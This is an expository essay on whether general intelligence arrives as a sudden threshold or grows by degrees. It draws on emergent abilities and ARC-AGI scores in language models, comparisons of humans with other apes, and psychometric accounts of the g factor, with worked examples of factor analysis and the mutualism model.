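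Researchers were already arguing about whether abilities appeared suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero as the computing power used to train them rose by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters.

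Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and counts as correct only if every symbol is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1% when p is 0.5, about 35% when p is 0.9 and about 90% when p is 0.99. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, its improvement became much smoother.

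This explains many jumps, but all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on certain tests until their error in predicting text fell below a particular level, even when the metric was continuous.

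Ruthenis compares the arrival of general intelligence to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get unseen examples right. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Its mechanism for addition had formed gradually, well before its score on new sums rose sharply. Ruthenis allows for a hidden build-up of this kind. But a half-built mechanism is a stage between having no mechanism and having a complete one, and in this small network only the score changed suddenly.

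### Chollet's test of new problems

Arithmetic is a poor test of fluid intelligence because a model may have seen millions of sums. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test to address this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers can give a system skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that has played a hundred million games of chess may beat a person who has played a thousand, but the person has learned much more from each game.

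Chollet formally defines intelligence as roughly the ratio of the skill a system reaches on a range of tasks to the built-in knowledge and experience it needed to get there. Tasks earn more credit the more they differ from anything the system has met. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, and the definition sets no point at which it begins.

The test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that nobody can train on them.

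An answer counts only if every cell is right, so the metric itself could produce a jump in scores. On a 100-cell grid, a system that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole grid right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has since made the test harder twice. It announced ARC-AGI-2, with harder grid puzzles, in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the newest version puts an AI into small turn-based games without instructions. The AI has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games.

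| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first public contest | about 20% |
| May 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | about 5% |
| September 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o1-preview | about 18% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% |
| Early 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best system | below 5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
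| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% |

The ARC-AGI-2 figures for early 2025 and for GPT-5.2 Pro come from IntuitionLabs, and the 2025 contest result comes from the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The latest contest score and the result for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores don't form a single curve, because contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware and commercial models don't.

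### Jumps and smooth rises

The results from 2024 look most like a threshold. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from about 0% to 5%, and then a preview of o3 reached 75.7% within months. OpenAI had changed its method as well as the size of its models. Both o1 and o3 work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. But o1-preview had already scored about 18% before the o3 preview, which OpenAI had trained on some of the public practice puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored about 53% at a medium setting.

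Scores on ARC-AGI-2 look more like the continuous improvement the commenter predicted, though they rose very fast. This is compatible with a threshold too, because a score is an average over many puzzles, and systems may learn ready-made procedures for more and more of them without being able to invent any. Ruthenis also expects a newly general system to rely mostly on such procedures, so its early scores might not show a sudden jump.

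A score can also jump when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level with the official setup. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as its reasoning effort went from medium to maximum. With a setup that preserved more of its reasoning, it scored above 98% at each of those effort levels, so extra effort made little difference.

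*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learned each new game without changing its model's weights. It tested guesses about the rules and wrote down which it had confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, and Frieder attributes results like this to many complementary choices rather than any single component. This is some evidence against a single missing ingredient, although all of those choices built on a language model that might already have had it.

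Low scores are also hard to interpret. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which they consider a sign of real fluid intelligence. On the threshold view, either this small program is generally intelligent or a system can solve new puzzles without being generally intelligent. The result fits the graded view more easily, since the program could have a little of the ability within a narrow range.

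The claim that language models have no fluid intelligence is no longer credible, even if it was true in 2023. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, in games that it had to work out for itself. Ruthenis had also cited the absence of scientific breakthroughs, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Ruthenis could say that models have crossed the threshold since 2023, or that they are still recombining known ideas. Ruthenis concedes in the post that nobody can tell a weak general intelligence from a very advanced collection of procedures by its behaviour.

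ARC-AGI also cannot show how far ability could extend beyond the human level, because its designers chose puzzles that people can solve. A perfect score would not distinguish a system slightly better than people from one vastly better.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. A commenter had proposed a stricter test to Ruthenis. Developers would remove everything about a field, such as complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute), from a model's training data. They would then give the model the problems that originally led to the field and see whether it could invent the field itself. Success would be strong evidence that the model could build and use new concepts, but it wouldn't show whether earlier models had lacked this ability or merely had less of it.

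## Whether humans differ from other apes in kind or in degree

Human evolution is another place, besides language models, to look for a threshold. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and only humans now do mathematics. If general intelligence is all or nothing, our ancestors are the only known natural case of a lineage gaining it.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference between human and animal minds one of degree and not of kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his statement that there is "no fundamental difference" between the mental faculties of man and the higher animals. The psychologist Derek Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes passages in which Darwin nevertheless calls the difference "enormous" and says it would "remain immense" even if an ape had improved as much as dogs have since they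 were wolves. Cathedrals and moon landings therefore don't refute him, and his opponents need to find a mental faculty that humans have and apes lack.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, propose one possible difference in kind. They think only humans reason about higher-order relations, which are relations between relations. Many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. A preschool child also understands that a bird goes with its nest as a dog goes with its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. In their view, the same ability lets people explain events and behaviour by causes they can't see, such as forces and beliefs.

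Some animals also seem to grasp sameness and difference. In the standard test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mismatched pair, CD. If the first pair is mismatched, it has to choose the mismatched one. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed versions of this test. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by picking the display that looks about as varied as the first.

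Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, is log₂ n bits for a display of n different icons and zero for a display of identical ones. With 16 icons the animal has to tell 4 bits from 0, but with two icons it has to tell 1 bit from 0, which is harder. Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people with 16 icons and then cut the sample display to two. The people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched but fell to chance when the icons differed, which is what we would expect if the baboons were judging variety.

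Two baboons are a small sample, and other animals may solve the problem differently. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) cite crows that matched pairs by shape, colour or size, and chimpanzees that reasoned about relations more easily after learning tokens for "same" and "different". Children under four have similar trouble until they have a word for the relation. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan asks whether external symbols are the source of the whole discontinuity. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might do better if they had the experiences that prepare children for relational thought.

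The crow results wouldn't persuade Penn and colleagues, who think no matching test of this kind can show a grasp of relations. Analogies between things that look nothing alike would be better evidence. A chimpanzee called Sarah, whom David Premack had trained to use plastic tokens, completed some of these, such as matching a lock and key with a can and can opener. But she was only one animal and was unusually well trained.

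Thomas Suddendorf, replying to Penn and colleagues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent discontinuity between humans and other apes to the extinction of all our closest relatives. More than a million years ago, some of those relatives were making symmetrical hand-axes, which takes more planning than striking a sharp flake off a stone but less than fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft. If those toolmakers were alive today, they might fill much of the gap. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution must have bridged it somehow, but their claim is about living species.

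### Apes and small children on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should lead by a similar margin on every task, but if humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, children this young should lead only on social tasks.

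| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Keeping track of a hidden reward | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Using a noise to locate a reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

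The averages fit the second prediction closely, but the tie on physical tasks is due in large part to the stick task, which each participant attempted only once and on which the chimpanzees did far better. On the other three tasks about cause and effect, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees about 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and suggest that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts. Penn and colleagues hold a similar view.

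The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half. Children's greater general ability might show less in what they can do at that age than in how fast they learn afterwards. Cantlon and Piantadosi report very large differences in learning speed. In one task, the animal gets food by tipping over the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds took 96. The task is not social, although a child who already knows the word "different" has a head start.

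### General factors in other animals

Researchers have also looked within other species for a general factor like the g factor in people. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a maze and a test of telling odours apart. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed this kind of evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence*. According to Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, the review shows general factors among individuals within several species and across species, but the evidence is ambiguous when researchers mix the two kinds of comparison.

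A general factor is therefore probably much older than humans. But it isn't the same as general intelligence, since even the mice that do best on laboratory tests can't learn algebra. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that the factor is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of minds, so it doesn't explain how minds work or how they evolved.

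Differences within a species may also have largely different causes from differences between species. Some racehorses are faster than others because they have had better training, but training isn't why horses are faster than tortoises. Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences among humans for much the same reason.

### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

In one experiment, a chimpanzee seemed to have a better memory than people. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young against nine university students, as Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reports. Numerals appeared briefly at scattered places on a touchscreen before blank squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, the students and a young chimpanzee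 called Ayumu were both right about 80% of the time when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, but at 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students hadn't. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched his accuracy on five numerals after practising. Jason Collins's blog post *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024) recounts how Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to beat Ayumu. Matsuzawa has also reported chimpanzees reaching 80% accuracy with eight numerals at the same speed, which would be harder to match.

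Other estimates of chimpanzee working memory (how much a mind can hold and use at once) vary widely. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a task in which chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to avoid the ones they had already tried. The best remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Read, Manrique and Walker, in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, dispute claims that the two species are similar. Collins gives their estimate for chimpanzees as about two items, plus or minus one, which is below the adult human level. If chimpanzees could hold as much in mind as people, that would be a serious problem for the theory that humans are apes with more capacity.

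### More capacity and more neurons

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that human intelligence arose from a general increase in information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. Rival theories based on one special ability, such as grammar or reading other minds, don't easily explain why humans are also better at so many other things, including simple memory tasks. A general increase in capacity would explain all of these advantages.

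A larger memory capacity could explain how a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind. To notice the repetition in ABAB, a mind has to hold four items, and a mind limited to three will never notice it, however many examples it sees. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that searches for short rules to describe a sequence, such as "write abb three times" for "abbabbabb". For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can only memorise it. Useful rules began to appear once the model could hold more than four or five items.

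An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. The ability that Penn and colleagues consider uniquely human might therefore appear once an ordinary ape mind can hold enough in mind at once. In one study, a child and a bonobo had similar language training from the age of three months. During nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood requests much longer than his own utterances, and he used word order to interpret them. He had particular trouble with requests to fetch two things, which fits a limit on memory better than a complete lack of grammar.

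Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n) as the input length n increases, it can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine can't check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because that requires counting, and counting to k takes about log₂ k bits of memory. A small difference in memory can thus separate two classes of machine. But the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, and every brain has a fixed size, so strictly speaking it puts humans and baboons in the same class.

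The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has made one part of capacity, the number of neurons, easier to measure. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid, counts the cell nuclei in a sample and estimates how many neurons the whole brain had. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. She estimates that the cortex has about 9 billion neurons in gorillas and orangutans and about 6 billion in chimpanzees. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but its cortex has fewer than 6 billion neurons.

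In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains get bigger, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, about the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay much the same size, and the human brain has about as many as we would expect in a primate brain of its weight, so it looks like a scaled-up primate brain rather than a new design. But one study counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than in the human cortex. If that count is right, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain human intelligence.

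### Culture that accumulates

Having two or three times as many cortical neurons doesn't seem enough to explain the difference between fishing for termites and flying to the Moon. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that no one person worked out how to fly to the Moon. He believes human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023).

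One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian outback in 1861. Aboriginal people lived well there, partly on a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without knowing the full method. They had the same kind of brain as the people around them but lacked the knowledge those people had inherited from earlier generations.

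A species that copies skills only slightly better than another could end up with ten times as many. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of its parents' skills and adds ten new ones. The number of skills then levels off at 10/(1 − f). Like the earlier sum for chains of ideas, this rises steeply as f nears 1, from 100 when f is 0.9 to 1,000 when f is 0.99. Real cultures are more complicated than this model. The difference in Herrmann and colleagues' study was also much larger, with children scoring 86% and other apes 10%.

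Culture can't explain everything, since the bonobo had an upbringing very similar to the child's but learned much less from it. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others itself takes capacity, because the learner has to keep pace with someone else. Penn and colleagues also think the difference goes deeper than culture, but they quote a contrary guess by Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. If that guess is even roughly right, much of Einstein's lead over the chimpanzee came from other people.

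### Deutsch on cats, wolves and dogs

Deutsch thinks animals have no creativity. Patel asked him about a cat that opens a door by jumping from a countertop onto the handle, although it has never seen anyone open a door that way. The cat seems to make a guess and test it, which looks like a limited form of creativity.

Deutsch replied that the cat was running an inherited program, since a program for jumping onto branches might also work on door handles. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that pattern of trees before, but its genes contain instructions for turning what it sees into suitable movements, and another wolf in the same circumstances would do the same. A dog stuck in a bush shakes itself because it has no program for making things temporarily worse in order to get out. People around a campfire can tell a story about a wolf that nearly ate them. Deutsch thinks this takes much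 less sophisticated programming than the chase, but no other animal can do it.

Patel had trouble imagining how a cat's ancestors could have acquired knowledge about handles. Deutsch can answer that the program is very general, but a more general program is harder to distinguish from a little creativity. His example of the dog is also too strong. Péter Pongrácz and colleagues found in 2001 that dogs could learn to get around a V-shaped fence by walking away from the food behind it, and that they learned faster after watching a person do it. Storytelling is also a poor test, because an animal might have ideas but no language to express them.

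Deutsch's guess that a rewired ape could run a human mind also conflicts with the capacity theory. He told Patel that the ape's smaller memory probably wouldn't matter, because people don't use all of their own memory. For example, he wasn't using his ability to play the piano while he was talking. But this argument is about how much a brain stores, while Cantlon and Piantadosi's examples depend on how much it can hold in mind at once, and people often use all of that capacity.

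### Whether the step could happen again

If more capacity turned apes into humans, still more might produce abilities that humans lack. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that some rules and patterns are already too long or complex for humans to comprehend. Most people can't follow the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" when they hear it. With a pencil, they can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator and the senator laughed, so the limit is on what they can understand unaided, not on what they can eventually understand. Writing helps less with a pattern across hundreds of items that nobody has noticed yet, because somebody still has to think of looking for it. Even so, the move from three items to four might have mattered more than any later increase will.

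If a single new ability separates humans from other apes, there may be no similar step above humans. A mind that can relate relations to one another can also relate the relations that result, so it may have no further ability of that sort to acquire. Penn and colleagues' account still leaves some room above humans. They compare minds with a physical symbol system, which handles symbols by exact rules as a computer does, and they say that humans approximate one more closely than other animals do. A machine might come closer still. Deutsch does rule out a mind with greater reach than ours, but he argues from universality rather than from the experiments on apes.

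On Henrich's account, a group of minds that passed on what they learned more reliably than humans do could surpass humanity, even if no member were cleverer than a person. In the simple model above, raising f from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of skills from 1,000 to 10,000. Machines that can copy their skills exactly would lose none between generations, so only the difficulty of finding new skills would slow them down.

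## The general factor in human test scores

Psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, studies how humans differ from one another, so it leaves out most of what separates humans from chimpanzees, which nearly all humans share. Its best-established finding is that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern called the positive manifold. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than not to be above average at mentally rotating shapes, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. The g factor summarises this overlap, though it can look like a direct measurement of general intelligence.

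### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's school results with the sharpness of their senses. He asked the 24 oldest children of a Berkshire village school which of two cards was darker, which of two weights was heavier and which of two notes was higher. At an expensive preparatory school, he compared the boys' sense of pitch with their rank in each subject.

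A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together. At the preparatory school, all 15 correlations among classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch and music were positive, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music. They also formed what Spearman called a hierarchy. Pitch correlated 0.66 with classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with mathematics, and the correlations of these subjects with music followed almost the same order.

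Spearman concluded that every task draws partly on one common function and partly on something specific to the task. He did not say what the common function was, and he allowed that it might be a group of functions.

He also reported a correlation of almost exactly 1 between what the measures of intelligence had in common and what the sensory tests had in common, after correcting for measurement error, which weakens correlations. One of his estimates was 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. His claim has not held up. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reports that very simple mental tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30.

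### Extracting a factor from four tests

Factor analysis is the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work. In its simplest form, it assumes that a person's score on each test is the sum of two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

Scores and g both have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other. The loading λᵢ is the test's correlation with g. Any two tests share only g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

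Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for digit memory. Vocabulary and number series then correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the full set of correlations is:

| | Number series | Mental rotation | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | | | 0.30 |

A psychologist starts with the six correlations and has to work back to the loadings. Three correlations are enough to recover the loading for vocabulary. Multiplying its correlations with number series and mental rotation, and dividing by the correlation between those two, leaves the square of the loading:

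λ₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8

Using number series and digit memory instead gives the same answer, since 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 is also 0.64.

This agreement is a test of the theory, and Spearman's tetrad rule generalizes it. If we split four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs, the result should be the same however we choose the pairs. Here 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168. If vocabulary and number series also shared something that the other tests lacked, such as the effects of good teaching, their correlation would be higher than 0.56 and the rule would fail.

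The correlations from Spearman's preparatory school nearly pass the test. Multiplying the correlation between classics and French by the one between English and mathematics gives 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53. Pairing classics with English and French with mathematics gives 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52. Pairing classics with mathematics and French with English gives 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47, which is a little low.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, averaging about 44%. The other 56% is unrelated to g, so a person can do much better on some tests than on others. If scores follow a bell curve, someone above average on vocabulary has a 69% chance of being above average on number series, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

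### Larger sets of tests

Spearman's theory of a single factor failed when psychologists gave people larger and more varied sets of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g would predict. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several independent abilities and no g, but those abilities turned out to correlate with one another too.

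Most psychologists now accept a hierarchy that allows for both results. To build it, researchers first find the group factors that best reproduce the correlations among the tests. They then extract g from the correlations among the group factors.

In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 data sets this way and found three levels. Many narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom. A few broad ones, including fluid and crystallized intelligence, are in the middle, and g alone is at the top. Floyd (2013) describes this as arguably the most widely accepted classification of human cognitive abilities. According to Kovacs and Conway, g usually accounts for 40% or 50% of the variance in a varied set of tests, so the four-test example is fairly typical.

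If g depended heavily on which tests a psychologist chose, it would tell us little about people. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this by studying 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives, who took 42 tests from three batteries. Different psychologists had designed the batteries with different ideas about intelligence. Johnson and colleagues extracted a g factor from each battery, and the three factors correlated 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These correlations are between the underlying factors, after allowing for error, so people's actual totals on the batteries would agree less closely.

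*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few of language. The g factors from different batteries correlated at 0.95 or higher, except in comparisons with a battery of only four very similar reasoning tests, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. A varied set of tests therefore seems to give nearly the same g regardless of which tests it includes. However, all of these batteries consisted of short tasks that psychologists thought suitable for measuring ability, and such tasks cover only a small part of what minds do.

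In the study of twins, loadings on g ranged from 0.85 for a test about relationships in a family tree to 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots. The three vocabulary tests loaded at 0.81 or 0.82, well above the 0.67 of Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles that many people regard as the purest test of g. Yet among broad abilities, fluid intelligence is closest to g, and in some analyses the two are indistinguishable. *More than just 1 g* treats this mismatch as a paradox that any account of g has to resolve.

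### School and work

Scores on g predict school results well. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found that g at age 11 correlated 0.81 with a general factor in their examination results at 16. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) tested whether g is the same as the common factor in tests of reading, writing and mathematics. In samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people, the correlation between the two factors averaged 0.83, so they overlap heavily but are not identical.

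Test scores predict job performance less well, and estimates of the correlation have fallen. For many years the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. That figure included a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, its employees' scores will vary little, and the correlation among them will be lower than among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett and colleagues describe flaws in how earlier reviews made this adjustment. Using much the same twentieth-century data, they estimated the correlation at 0.31.

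*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then estimated the correlation at 0.22 using data from this century. Some specialists think that the new corrections are too small. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers would do the better job 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now be the best predictor.

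Whatever the right figure is, prediction doesn't reveal why test scores correlate in the first place. There are four main explanations.

### One common cause

Perhaps people differ in a single property of the brain that affects their performance on everything. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck suggested how efficiently nerve cells transmit signals. A single property would explain why different batteries give the same g, since each battery would be measuring that property's effects.

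Nobody has found a single property of the brain that explains most of the variance in g. Kovacs and Conway cite research in which the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects distant regions, explained about 10% of it. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.4 with intelligence in adults, which means it explains about 16% of the variance.

Brain damage is a problem for the version of this explanation in which people use the same general ability for verbal and spatial tasks. An injury can ruin someone's spatial abilities and spare their verbal ones, and a different injury can do the reverse. This is less of a problem for Jensen, who denied that g was a mental ability or process. Slow nerve cells could hold back many separate abilities, just as a poor electricity supply affects every appliance in a house.

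### Many independent elements

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that g could appear without any common cause. He supposed that the mind contains very many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

Suppose there are 10,000 elements, all equally important, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements it uses. Vocabulary uses 64% of them, number series 49%, mental rotation 36% and digit memory 25%. Vocabulary then draws on 6,400 elements and number series on 4,900. If the selections are random, we expect 49% of the 6,400 to be among the 4,900, which is 3,136 shared elements. The correlation between two sums of this kind is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

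3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

Tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). The square roots of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the expected correlations are the same as in the earlier example. They obey the tetrad rule, and factor analysis would produce a g that explained 44% of the variance. But all four tests share only about 282 of the 10,000 elements, and no element affects another.

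The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a version of this in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and added these up in different combinations to make 11 tests. In the first run, a single factor described 48% of the variance and passed a standard statistical check for whether one factor was enough. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%, but every run produced a general factor from unrelated abilities. Shalizi points out that such a factor could even look heritable, so evidence that genes influence g does not favour a common cause.

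Jensen and Eysenck had several objections to the sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should need few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards must involve many of the same elements, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. And if every test draws on elements from all over the mind, brain damage should weaken every ability a little, but it often impairs one and spares the rest.

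Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed what he wanted to explain. Tredoux argues that if any element might help with any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson merely replaced one g with thousands of little ones. This is a fair criticism of sampling as a theory of the mind. But we still can't infer a common cause from the correlations, because they fit both a mind with thousands of unrelated parts and a mind with one crucial property, which are very different.

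### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to learn strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism, after relationships in nature that benefit both species, and they adapted its equation from ecology:

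dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and the left-hand side is how fast it is changing. The growth rate is aᵢ. Kᵢ is the level at which the ability would stop growing without help from other abilities, and it differs from person to person. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers every ability except i. The first term on the right describes growth that slows as the ability nears Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from other abilities.

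Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, K averages 3 and every M is 0.05. A typical ability therefore settles where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times the level it would reach alone. If someone's limit for one ability is higher by 1, that ability ends up about 1.14 higher, and each of the other 15 also ends up about 0.19 higher.

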